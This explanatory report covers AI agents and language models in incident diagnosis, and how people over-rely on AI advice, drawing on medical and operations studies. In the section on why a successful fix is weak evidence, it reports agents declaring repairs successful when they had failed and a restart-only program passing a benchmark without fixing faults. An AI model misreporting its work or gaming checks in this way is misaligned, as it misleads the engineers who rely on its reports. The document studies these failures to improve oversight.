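Asking several models and taking the majority answer can miss real faults. In *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (2026), a study of wireless network faults, majority voting mislabelled half of the confirmed failures as "no issue" or "insufficient evidence".

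The same evidence may also mislead both the agent and the checker. Suppose an agent gives 100 diagnoses, 40 of them wrong, and the checker catches 90% of the wrong ones. Four get through. Now suppose 20 of the 40 come from evidence that misleads most models, such as a prominent alert from a healthy service. If the checker catches only a fifth of those and 90% of the rest, 18 get through, 16 of them based on the misleading evidence. Sauron's 97% doesn't rule this out, because researchers planted the failures and the record contained the evidence that exposed them. Using another company's model as the checker may help, but the same log can mislead both models.

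### Training a model to leave a case open

A space for "undetermined" in a report is useful only if the model uses it. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested this with medical questions whose correct answer was unavailable. Models could choose "insufficient information", but the best model, GPT-4o, chose it only 38.2% of the time. GPT-4o is an old model, but newer ones have a similar problem.

*Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) uses real server incidents and official investigations of transport accidents, chemical accidents and vehicle defects, many of which ended without establishing a cause. The model starts with a short brief and a list of evidence titles, requests items from the list, and then declares the case closed or not closed. The main test has 64 cases from the official reports. Investigators had found the cause in 23 of them and left it undetermined in 41.

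In one case, a small aircraft failed to climb on two attempts, took off on a third and hit trees. A later test found one weak cylinder, but the test was unsupervised and the maintenance records were missing. The official finding was a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons. An untrained model with nine billion parameters declared an engine failure. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote that the reason for the weak cylinder could not be determined, but it still closed the case.

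Gemini identified the right cause in 84% of the 64 cases. But in 91% of its answers, it stated as fact something the evidence only suggested, and it treated 17 of the 41 undetermined cases as settled.

Bi, Wang and Ma then trained the small model on 545 example investigations, including many that ended without a cause. In a second round, they gave it a reward of +1 for correctly deciding whether to close a case or leave it open, and −1 for deciding wrongly. They also tested whether each model's decisions depended on the evidence, by removing either the items that supported the conclusion or the same number of other items. The last column shows how much less often each model closed a case when the supporting items were removed.

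| Model | Closed cases with a known cause | Left undetermined cases open | Overstated the evidence | Drop in closures without the support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, untrained | 81% | 19% | 97% | 6 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 59% | 91% | 7 points |
| Small model, trained on examples | 45% | 94% | 35% | 26 points |
| Same model, after rewards | 81% | 85% | 38% | 16 points |

Training on examples made the small model more cautious but hardly better at finding causes, with accuracy rising from 54% to 56%. It also left more than half of the solvable cases unresolved. The rewards corrected much of that, but the model's decisions then depended less on the evidence.

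The rewarded model's accuracy averages 83.3% across the first two columns, but a rule that looks only at a case's source, and reads none of the evidence, averages 83.0%. The rule scores this high because most of the aviation and vehicle-defect cases had no official cause, while most cases from the other safety boards did. The rewarded model has a clear advantage only in comparisons within each source, where it scores 74% and the rule scores 50%.

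Instructions alone had little effect. Bi, Wang and Ma told the untrained model to keep notes in a set format, listing hypotheses and the evidence for and against each, much like the rewritten checkout report. It still overstated the evidence in 95% of its answers. Larger models may respond better to such a format, but a company can't assume that a new template has solved the problem. The training also needed the examples without a cause. When the researchers removed them, the model never left a case open.

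The measured rates of overstatement depend on which model judges the answers. GPT-6 Sol, which had also written the training examples, found overstatement in 91% of Gemini's answers and 35% of the trained model's. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same answers and found it in 55% and 11%, respectively. Both judges agree that training helped, but they differ on what counts as overstatement.

When an agent leaves a case open, it should also tell people what to look for. The trained model named specific missing evidence in only 32% of the cases it left open. Gemini was far better at this, so a company might get more useful reports by having one model decide whether to close a case and another describe what evidence is missing.

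Confidence figures are harder to get right than a yes-or-no decision. The wireless network study found that the models' own confidence was uninformative. *ARGUS* (2026), a system for diagnosing Kubernetes incidents, instead computes a confidence label using fixed rules, which require both that the tools ran reliably and that several sources agree. A computed score in the wireless study was also poorly calibrated, because the system made too few mistakes for the score to predict.

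A team needs many diagnoses that have been checked to calibrate its confidence labels. If 16 of 20 "high confidence" diagnoses prove right, the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. If 160 of 200 prove right, the range narrows to about 74% to 85%. A small company may not diagnose 200 outages in several years, and by then it will have changed models.

### Accurate observations can still mislead

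An agent's choice of what to observe already involves a judgment about the cause. Even if every entry in the checkout report's "Observed" row were true, correctly labelled and linked to a receipt, the report would still steer the engineer towards capacity as the cause.

The "Not checked" row is only a partial remedy, because the agent can list only what it thought of. Wang and colleagues could specify the evidence each diagnosis required because they had caused the faults. In a real outage, nobody has a list of the required evidence. Engineers can write a general checklist in advance, with items such as customer numbers, cache performance and recent releases, and require the agent to mark each as checked or not. The data profile that DiagGuard gives an agent before its first query could help build the checklist.

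Some words add an inference to an observation. "Error rate 0.2%" is a measurement, but "error rate normal" also includes a judgment about what is usual and whether it matters. A participant in a study at Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment, said that if you are told something looks normal, "then you might not even think about looking there".

### Caveats that go unread

In that study, *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026), six Westermo practitioners read AI reports on two real failures from the company's nightly tests. Each report had fields for the root cause, confidence, evidence, reasoning steps, next steps, assumptions and limitations. A single agent produced a report in about 40 seconds for 0.75 Swedish kronor, less than ten US cents. A team of agents took about 130 seconds and cost twice as much, but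 its reports weren't consistently better.

The practitioners valued the evidence most, because it led them to relevant log entries even when they rejected the stated cause. They found the confidence value hard to interpret. They suggested hiding the reasoning steps, assumptions and limitations at first, but wanted a low or medium confidence value shown near the top. Six people at one company are too few to establish a general preference, but *ARGUS* uses a similar layout. Its reports put the root cause near the top and end with a collapsed list of the sources the agent consulted and the tool calls that failed.

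These choices are reasonable for someone handling an outage. StatPearls warns that long electronic notes burden busy clinicians, and cites a study in which doctors found information faster and more accurately when the assessment and plan came first. But if the designers collapse every caveat, the engineer sees the same three confident sentences as before.

Most limitations don't affect what the engineer should do next, so the report can keep them collapsed. But an unchecked fact that could change the repair should appear right beside the cause. The checkout report can do this in one line: "Possibly a shortage of servers; cache and customer numbers not checked."

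## Whether explanations and required checks help people catch errors

A line such as "cache and customer numbers not checked" helps only if the engineer who reads it checks them. Researchers have tried many ways of presenting AI advice so that people notice when it is wrong. To judge whether one works, a reader needs to know how often people accepted wrong advice and how often they accepted right advice, because anything that makes people distrust an AI will lower both rates.

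Suppose doctors follow an AI's diagnosis 80% of the time and otherwise rely on their own judgement, which is right 60% of the time. A warning on the screen makes them follow the AI's diagnosis only 60% of the time, whether that diagnosis is right or wrong. The table shows how often they reach the right diagnosis.

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 92% | 84% |
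| AI wrong | 12% | 24% |
| Average if the AI is wrong in half of cases | 52% | 54% |
| Average if the AI is wrong in one case in ten | 84% | 78% |

The warning hasn't helped the doctors tell good advice from bad. A trial in which the AI is wrong in half of the cases would still show an improvement, but in a hospital where the AI is wrong one time in ten, the warning would lead to more misdiagnoses.

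### Three formats for a diagnosis

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each from a *New England Journal of Medicine* image quiz. Each case had a short description and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis with no time limit. One group worked without a language model. Each of the other three saw GPT-4's answers, including its mistakes, in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

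| Format | GPT-4 right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first item) | 65% | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Where the table gives a range, the figure depended on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant.

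Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot the model's errors. Radiologists did much better with it than with the list, but they followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the full reasoning as with almost none. They also followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was faulty (94%) than when it was sound (91%). If they had been using the reasoning to check the diagnosis, faulty reasoning should have led some of them to reject right diagnoses.

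Part of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a diagnosis alone. The step-by-step format still did better after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, they found no significant benefit. They point out that this restriction also removes the cases in which the AI's help mattered most.

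The list did badly even though it often included the correct diagnosis. In three of the seven cases where its first diagnosis was wrong, the second was right. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so the reader stops thinking of others. The rewritten checkout report also lists several causes, but unlike GPT-4's lists, it includes a check that tells them apart. The experiment can't show whether adding such a check would be enough.

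As in the Madrid consultations, some of the shared errors in the last column may have had nothing to do with the AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, a 2026 study, shows how large that share can be. Pathologists gave the same answer as a wrong AI in 93 of 120 readings, but in 81 of those 93 their diagnosis without the AI had also been wrong, so they had switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 12.

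### How each intervention is supposed to work

Changing the format is one of several ways to make people examine advice more closely.

| Intervention | How it is supposed to help |
|---|---|
| Show the AI's confidence | People save their effort for the doubtful cases. |
| List several causes | People don't settle on the first one. |
| Use uncertain wording | "I'm not sure" prompts the reader to check. |
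| Make the person commit first | The AI's answer can't anchor someone who hasn't seen it, and a disagreement is a reason to look again. |
| Delay the advice | People work on the problem while they wait. |
| Require a reason for accepting | People have to look at the evidence to write one. |
| Train users | People who know the AI's typical errors look out for them. |

### Marking the doubtful cases

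Uncertain wording can be very effective in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI tries to pick it out from 24 similar ones. The person can't see which piece the AI has picked. The researchers asked the 210 participants whether they would accept each move.

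With the AI's original messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong moves and couldn't tell them from the right ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message and an expression of doubt to the messages about wrong moves. With these changes, people accepted only 36% of the wrong moves but still accepted 74% of the right ones.

But the researchers knew which moves were wrong, information that an agent investigating an outage wouldn't have. When they placed the doubts according to the model's uncertainty, people deferred to the doubts but didn't make better decisions. That uncertainty was a very weak predictor of which moves were wrong, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

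Better calibration wouldn't necessarily solve this. The model gave its choices an average probability of 97%, but only 53% of them were right. Asking the model separately how likely each piece was reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 44 percentage points to 15. But a model that gave "53%" for every move would have no gap, and its probabilities wouldn't help people tell which moves were wrong.

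Even when an AI's confidence separates good advice from bad, people need a way to resolve the doubtful cases. Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people sensibly relied more on high-confidence advice but made no better decisions, because they too struggled with the cases the AI was unsure about. An engineer who reads "low confidence" has an advantage over those participants if she can run another query.

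*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from clinicians. Seventy-two AI-trained doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, and a traffic-light signal and numerical rating for each recommendation. The rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families.

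The doctors with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. That is encouraging, but Qazi and colleagues' main result combines the cases with and without errors. Because half of the cases contained errors, doctors could have scored somewhat higher just by distrusting the AI in general, as in the invented example. The traffic light may also work less well on a model's natural mistakes, which the models that do the rating can miss.

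A system can also withhold its less certain predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compares clinicians' accuracy on cases that the AI got wrong. Clinicians were right 63% of the time on their own, 53% with all of the AI's predictions and 62% when the less certain ones were withheld. Withholding predictions restored almost all of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then missed more cases of disease. Some may have taken a missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong, which is a reason for an agent to write "undetermined" instead of leaving the line blank.

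### Thinking before seeing the advice

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested the effect of making people commit to an answer or wait before seeing an AI's suggestion. In the study, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions, and one in four was wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to choose an ingredient themselves, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

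The three checks did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them. The middle row is approximate because it was calculated from the other two.

| Participants chose the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion with a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the suggestion was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| When the suggestion was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

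The checks cut acceptance of wrong suggestions from 64% to 48%, while acceptance of right ones fell by only about 5 points. But right suggestions were three times as common, so overall accuracy hardly changed, and participants still did much worse on the wrong suggestions than people with no AI. The checks could still be worthwhile if a wrong answer does far more harm than a right one does good. Participants found the versions with checks more complex, and the more they liked or trusted the system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong.

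Making doctors write their own answers before they see an AI's analysis may not improve their performance. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), had 70 American doctors work through up to six written cases in an hour with a customised GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

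The trial had no planted errors, and GPT-4 was very accurate on these cases, so its influence usually helped. Among doctors who gave their own answers before seeing the AI's analysis, scores for the diagnosis and next steps then rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Having doctors commit to a diagnosis first also made the AI less independent. They pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI often repeated them, despite being instructed to analyse the case independently first. The AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of 29 such cases, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. An engineer who wants a second opinion would therefore do better to write down her own diagnosis but keep it from the agent until the agent has answered.

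Holding back advice to keep people from anchoring on it may instead leave them anchored on their own first guess. Spitzer and colleagues cite a trial in which family doctors benefited from suggestions that came before they had formed a hypothesis, but hardly at all from later ones.

There is less evidence for requiring a written reason. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists it among the checks that have reduced overreliance, but notes that people often find the most effective checks frustrating. People could also meet the requirement by copying from the agent's report. The engineer in the checkout example could copy "processors are 97% busy" and approve the six servers. To prevent this, the form would have to ask for something the report doesn't contain, such as the number of customers.

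*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study with 373 participants in which three required checks did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The checks were least effective for people who don't enjoy demanding mental work.

### Training people to expect errors

Doctors trained in AI can still be misled, as in the earlier trial in Pakistan. The 72 doctors in the traffic-light trial had also been trained in AI, and they did better when each case came with a warning. Doctors who have learned that AI makes mistakes can't tell from that alone which of six answers is wrong.

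*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) found that medical students who had not yet begun hospital placements gained most from AI when their own diagnoses were weakest, but they too did not seem to distinguish its helpful influence from its harmful influence. The researchers recommend teaching the limits of AI and discussing practice cases with a tutor afterwards.

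Older studies of training to reduce diagnostic errors, which did not involve AI, had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports that mental health professionals made fewer errors on written cases after a course on common biases, but medical students' error rate did not improve after similar training. None of these studies compared trained and untrained people who received the same wrong AI advice, so they can't show how much training protects people from such advice.

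Practice with feedback may help people more than a lecture. Poelitz and colleagues cite research by Rechkemmer and Yin in which whether people accepted an AI's advice depended more on the accuracy they had seen than on its stated confidence. For an operations team, that would mean having staff try an agent on past outages, including ones it misdiagnoses, and telling them the actual cause after each.

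### When an explanation is worth checking

A fluent explanation is persuasive even when it gives the wrong cause, as in the checkout example. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then its explanation. Compared with the AI's answer alone, the explanation made them more confident but no more accurate, and its effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

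Fluent language may make matters worse than a bare answer would, but this is less certain. Sánchez considers it plausible but found no study that tested it directly. In Spitzer's experiment, radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about equally often with and without the reasoning.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations in earlier experiments failed to reduce overreliance because they took too much work to check. A person can accept the AI's answer without effort, check it, or do the whole task alone. If an AI answers a question about a passage of text and explains why, the reader has to read the passage to check the explanation, and by then could have answered the question without the AI. Many people will reasonably skip the check. They have much more reason to check when the task is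 hard and the explanation is easy to verify.

In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, people accepted fewer of them when given an explanation, and the reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a right one earned them more money.

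Findings from other settings fit this argument. Liu and colleagues note in their review that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that in a question-answering experiment, explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate answer changes by 12%.

But a citation helps only if people follow it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites one experiment in which access to sources may have helped people spot wrong answers, and another in which citations raised trust even when the sources gave weak support. People can check a link to the exact log line in seconds, but a link to a 40-page manual may only make the report look well researched.

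A diagnosis is also harder to check than a route through a maze, where a wrong route runs into a visible wall. The engineer with the checkout report could have clicked through to the processor graph, confirmed the 97% figure and still bought the servers. An explanation makes a diagnosis easy to verify only if it points to a quick test that can distinguish the proposed cause from other possible causes.

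Engineers in an outage also have less time than most of these participants. The clearest figures for right and wrong advice come from people working on meals and puzzles, who had only a small payment at stake. The radiologists could take as long as they liked, and Everett's doctors spent more than ten minutes on each case. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested people under time pressure in a pathology experiment, where wrong AI advice overturned correct judgements in 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the loss of accuracy worse. An outage might differ from this experiment, because an engineer who skips a slow check may still do one that takes two minutes.

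<!-- Note to the editor: the research contained no experiment that isolates a written reason for accepting advice, and none that compares trained with untrained users on the same wrong AI advice. A 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues on first-person hedging is left out because the only summary of its accuracy result in the research may be wrong; the original is worth checking. -->

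## Deciding whether to test a diagnosis or act on it

An engineer who receives a diagnosis can apply the fix at once or check the cause first. The better choice depends on the probability *p* that the diagnosis is right, the extra loss *L* if she tries the wrong fix first, and the cost *t* of a test that settles the matter. She needs the right fix in the end either way, so its cost doesn't affect the choice. If she acts at once, she loses *L* with a probability of 1 − *p*. If she tests first, she always pays *t*. She should therefore test first when

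(1 − *p*)*L* > *t*

### The checkout page in minutes

Suppose an agent correctly diagnoses 70% of outages like the shop's. The right fix takes 10 minutes, trying the wrong one first adds 40 minutes, and a decisive test takes 5 minutes. Acting on the diagnosis immediately takes an average of 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 22 minutes, while testing it first takes 5 + 10 = 15 minutes.

| Chance that the diagnosis is right | Average time if she acts at once | Average time if she tests first |
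|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 70% | 22 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 87.5% | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 95% | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |

Acting at once is better only when *p* is above 0.875. That threshold depends heavily on how much harm a wrong fix can do. If the wrong fix might delete customers' orders, and the shop would rather put up with 1,000 more minutes of slow pages than lose them, the engineer should test unless she is more than 99.5% sure.

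Strictly, *p* is the probability that the fix is right, and a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a correct fix. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 39.5 to 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents received an invalid recovery action.

### What overconfidence costs

Now suppose the agent claims to be 95% sure, although diagnoses like this one are right only 70% of the time. The engineer expects to lose 0.05 × 40 = 2 minutes by skipping a five-minute test, so she skips it. Her outages last 22 minutes on average instead of 15.

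She may not notice that skipping the test loses time overall. In 70 of every 100 incidents, the diagnosis is right and skipping the test saves her 5 minutes. In the other 30, skipping it loses her 35 minutes. Most of her experience therefore suggests that the tests are a waste of time.

An underconfident agent does less damage here. If it reports 70% confidence when the true figure is 95%, she runs tests she doesn't need and loses 3 minutes per incident. A wrong figure does no harm if it leads to the same choice as the true one. For example, if the agent reports 80% when the true figure is 60%, she tests either way. A team with enough checked diagnoses can use the agent's track record instead of its reported confidence, and only needs to know whether the true figure is above or below 87.5%.

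### The medical threshold model

Pauker and Kassirer worked out a more general rule for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). It allows for tests that give wrong results or harm the patient, and for the option of not treating. The doctor compares the probability of disease with two thresholds. She neither tests nor treats if the probability is below the lower threshold, treats without testing if it is above the upper one, and tests and follows the result if it is in between.

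Let *B* be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* the harm of treating someone who doesn't. With no test available, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above *H* / (*H* + *B*). A test adds its sensitivity (*Se*, the share of people with the disease whom it detects) and its specificity (*Sp*, the share of people without it whom it clears). de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give the formulas for a harmless test. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015), in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, include the harm of the test itself, written here as *h*. Together these give

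lower threshold = [(1 − *Sp*)*H* + *h*] / [(1 − *Sp*)*H* + *Se* × *B*]

upper threshold = [*Sp* × *H* − *h*] / [*Sp* × *H* + (1 − *Se*)*B*]

If a treatment has *B* = 9 and *H* = 1, and a harmless test has 90% sensitivity and specificity, the doctor should test when the probability of disease is between 1.2% and 50%. If the test has a harm of 0.2, the range shrinks to between 3.7% and 39%. At a harm of 0.72, the range disappears, and she should decide without the test. The test's harm matters for procedures such as a prostate biopsy, which can cause bleeding and sepsis.

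The engineer's rule is a special case. With a perfect test, the upper threshold becomes 1 − *h*/*H*, which is 0.875 again if the test takes 5 minutes and a wrong fix adds 40. An imperfect test helps her less. If it points to the right cause 90% of the time, testing first takes 19 minutes on average, still less than the 22 minutes for acting at once. At 80%, testing first takes 23 minutes, so she should act at once.

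In *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013) applied the model to people with a fever in rural Burkina Faso. They estimated that untreated malaria kills 3.7% of young children who have it and 0.14% of older patients, and they assumed that the drugs kill one patient in 10,000. The table leaves out the price of tests and drugs.

| Patient with a fever | Probability of malaria | Range in which to test | Decision |
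|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5, dry season | 3.2% | 0.08–3.1% | Treat without testing |
| Under 5, rainy season | 63.1% | 0.2–3.2% | Treat without testing |
| 5 or older, dry season | 1.7% | 1.8–89.9% | Neither test nor treat |
| 5 or older, rainy season | 25.1% | 3–60.9% | Test |

According to a calculation that counts only deaths from malaria and from the drugs, a nurse should treat a young child with a 3.2% chance of malaria without testing, but should test an adult with a 25% chance before treating him. This is because a missed case is much more dangerous in the child. But a child with pneumonia may also die because the nurse blamed malaria and stopped looking for other causes. Including that harm would raise the thresholds for treating without a test and make testing more attractive.

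### Choosing a test that separates the causes

To find a test that separates the three possible causes of the checkout page problem, the engineer can write down what she would expect to see under each one before she looks at the data.

| Check | Too few servers | Failed cache | Slow code in the new release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor use | High | High | High |
| Customers, compared with noon | Up | Flat | Flat |
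| Cache's share of answers | Normal at first | Low | Normal at first |
| What changed first | Customer numbers | Cache's share, hours after the release | Processor use, minutes after the release |

The first row is useless as a test. An agent could measure the processors on all twelve servers, report twelve findings that support its diagnosis, and still not know any more about the cause. Claude's graph of rising requests at Anthropic had the same weakness.

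If the leading theory is a shortage of servers, customer numbers are the best thing to check first, because the theory is wrong if they haven't grown. Two possible causes would then remain, and the cache's share of requests and the order of events can distinguish them. If customer numbers rose before the cache's share fell, the overload probably caused the fall.

A query that fails, for example by timing out, gives no evidence for or against a suspected cause. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that records whether each query returned data, found nothing, returned only part of the data or failed. An empty result can count against a cause only if the query covered the right system and time and had permission to read the data.

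The choice of test depends on its cost as well as on how well it can distinguish between possible causes. *Plumbline* (2026) describes an agent that looks for faults in the training of large AI models, where repeating a failed job is slow and expensive. At each stage, the agent chooses the cheapest test that could rule out its current theory, such as running one operation on an ordinary processor. It repeats the full job only at the end, with a single change, to confirm the cause or the fix.

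A test can distinguish only between causes that someone has thought of. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents diagnose and repair live systems, simulated a disk that intermittently failed to read data. Two agents tried the problem three times each. Both blamed the application's error handling every time, and neither proposed checking the disk.

### Why a successful fix is weak evidence

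A system's recovery after a fix is weak evidence that the diagnosis was right, though people naturally treat it as confirmation. Clark and colleagues found that agents repaired the system in 68 to 89% of runs when their diagnosis was right, but also in 22 to 62% of runs when it was wrong. After a wrong diagnosis, some agents recognised a symptom and applied a remedy that worked for reasons they hadn't understood, while others saw that the failure persisted and tried something else.

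For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the two figures were 84% and 54%. If its diagnosis starts with a 70% chance of being right, a recovery raises that to only about 78%:

(0.7 × 0.84) / (0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.54) = 0.78

A failure to recover is more informative and lowers it to about 45%. These figures cover everything the agent tried in a run. Recovery straight after one specific fix would be somewhat stronger evidence, but it may still be a coincidence, because people tend to intervene when things are at their worst and some problems, such as a Friday evening rush, end by themselves.

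Clark and colleagues also report that a program could pass 8 of the 18 repair problems in ITBench, an older benchmark, just by restarting things repeatedly. The restarts cleared the alert without removing the fault.

Fu and colleagues tested for this directly. Their benchmark has 20 repair tasks in working applications, 12 of which involve more than one fault. After each repair, it restarts the affected service or repeats a fault's trigger. In 782 of 1,948 failed attempts, the agent's change was in place when it declared success but failed this check. In 756, the agent declared success while the service was still performing outside its normal limits. Across eight models, raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the success rate only from 39.2% to 43.8%, while the cost more than doubled.

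An engineer who sees no improvement after two minutes might make the opposite mistake and discard the right diagnosis. Of 1,638 attempts that included every step of the correct repair, 340 failed only because the service hadn't recovered, for example because a backlog of work was still draining or the fault had left duplicate records behind.

She can get better evidence by predicting the result before she applies the fix. If a failed cache is the cause, repairing it should speed up the page and return the share of requests the cache answers to 90%. That share should stay there for longer than the cache took to fill up last time. With a software bug, the best evidence is a small test that fails before the repair and passes after it. *Linglong Agent Service* (2026) describes an agent whose instructions require such a test. The failure must match the original error, and if the agent can't reproduce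 it, it must report that the change is unverified and explain why. However, the software doesn't enforce these instructions.

### Acting before anyone knows the cause

Some actions help whatever the cause turns out to be. The shop could make customers queue before they reach the checkout, which would reduce the load whichever of the three theories is right. A doctor can give oxygen to a patient who needs it before knowing whether the cause is pneumonia or a blood clot.

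These actions also affect whether to test next. If *L* and *t* both consist only of minutes of outage, the queue makes every minute less harmful and the rule gives the same answer as before. But if the wrong fix could destroy data, the queue reduces the harm from waiting without reducing that loss, so testing becomes more attractive.

Rolling back the latest change is less general but often works. When Gmail delivered messages late around the world in April 2022, Google's engineers rolled back a configuration change and restored service in 65 minutes. In the file-attachment incident, they disabled attachments and rolled back the change to the load balancer. When Tran and colleagues asked a model how to resolve this incident, it recommended "identifying the root cause" and "implementing a fix", neither of which an engineer can do in a hurry.

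In medicine, severe illness can justify treating a disease on thin evidence. De Rooij and colleagues review a study in which clinicians decided whether to treat hypothetical patients with HIV for possible tuberculosis. Their choices implied that they would treat stable hospital patients only if the probability of tuberculosis was above about 80%. The threshold was 3.4% for unstable patients and close to zero for unstable patients who might have tuberculous meningitis. Dangerous treatments call for stronger evidence. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion, where doctors want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis.

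### When a reversible step does harm

A service comes back after a restart, but the engineer can't recover what was in its memory. In the shop, the useless old answers in the cache are the best clue to the bad setting, and a restart deletes them. She could first save a list of the cache's contents and a copy of its settings, which might take a minute. If there are several identical machines, she can restart all but one and keep that one out of service for inspection.

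The order of work matters especially after a cyberattack, because removing the attacker can also erase evidence of the attack. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) divides the response into six stages: contain the attack, assess it, preserve the evidence, remove the attacker, strengthen the system and restore service. Isolating a machine limits the damage straight away, and the team can copy its disk before cleaning it.

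Diverting traffic can spread a fault. Ghosh and colleagues describe a type of incident at Meta in which servers reject requests and crash, sometimes because the requests are incompatible with the software. Sending those requests to healthy servers could crash those servers too.

Rolling back can also fail when the diagnosis is right. In one of Clark and colleagues' problems, a hotel-booking application gives up on each connection after 50 milliseconds and retries up to 30 times. A brief strain on the processors makes requests time out, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the strain ends. An engineer who correctly identifies the strain and removes it will see no improvement, and may conclude that her diagnosis was wrong.

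A company that automates rollbacks needs to know how often they are mistaken. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) gives an example in which an agent rolls back 18 of 20 harmful changes and 2 of 20 healthy ones. Those are good results, but most real changes are healthy. If 50 of 1,000 changes were harmful, the same agent would correctly roll back 45 and wrongly roll back 95. That many mistakes may be acceptable if a rollback takes a minute, but not if each one removes a security fix.

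### Agents that run the tests themselves

Meta's Diviner keeps a list of possible causes and marks each as supported, refuted or unresolved. Before each check, it states the question and the expected result. A second agent reviews the proposed conclusion and turns unsupported claims into new checks. If time runs out, Diviner reports what it has ruled out or which test to run next, and people decide what to do.

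In the incidents that Ghosh and colleagues could score, Diviner identified the exact cause in 45% and pointed people in a useful direction in 60%. It typically took 7 minutes to produce a first useful theory and 15 to finish. Teams that had written their own diagnostic procedures for Diviner took about 52% less time to get from detection to mitigation when they used it, while teams without such procedures took 0 to 10% less. This wasn't a controlled experiment, so differences in the kinds of incident, staffing or monitoring could explain part of the reduction.

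Ghosh and colleagues also ran the same Claude model on the same past incidents with and without Diviner. With Diviner, the model's score for finding the exact cause rose by 11 percentage points and its average time fell by about half. Diviner also gave the model procedures and records of past incidents, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from testing rival causes.

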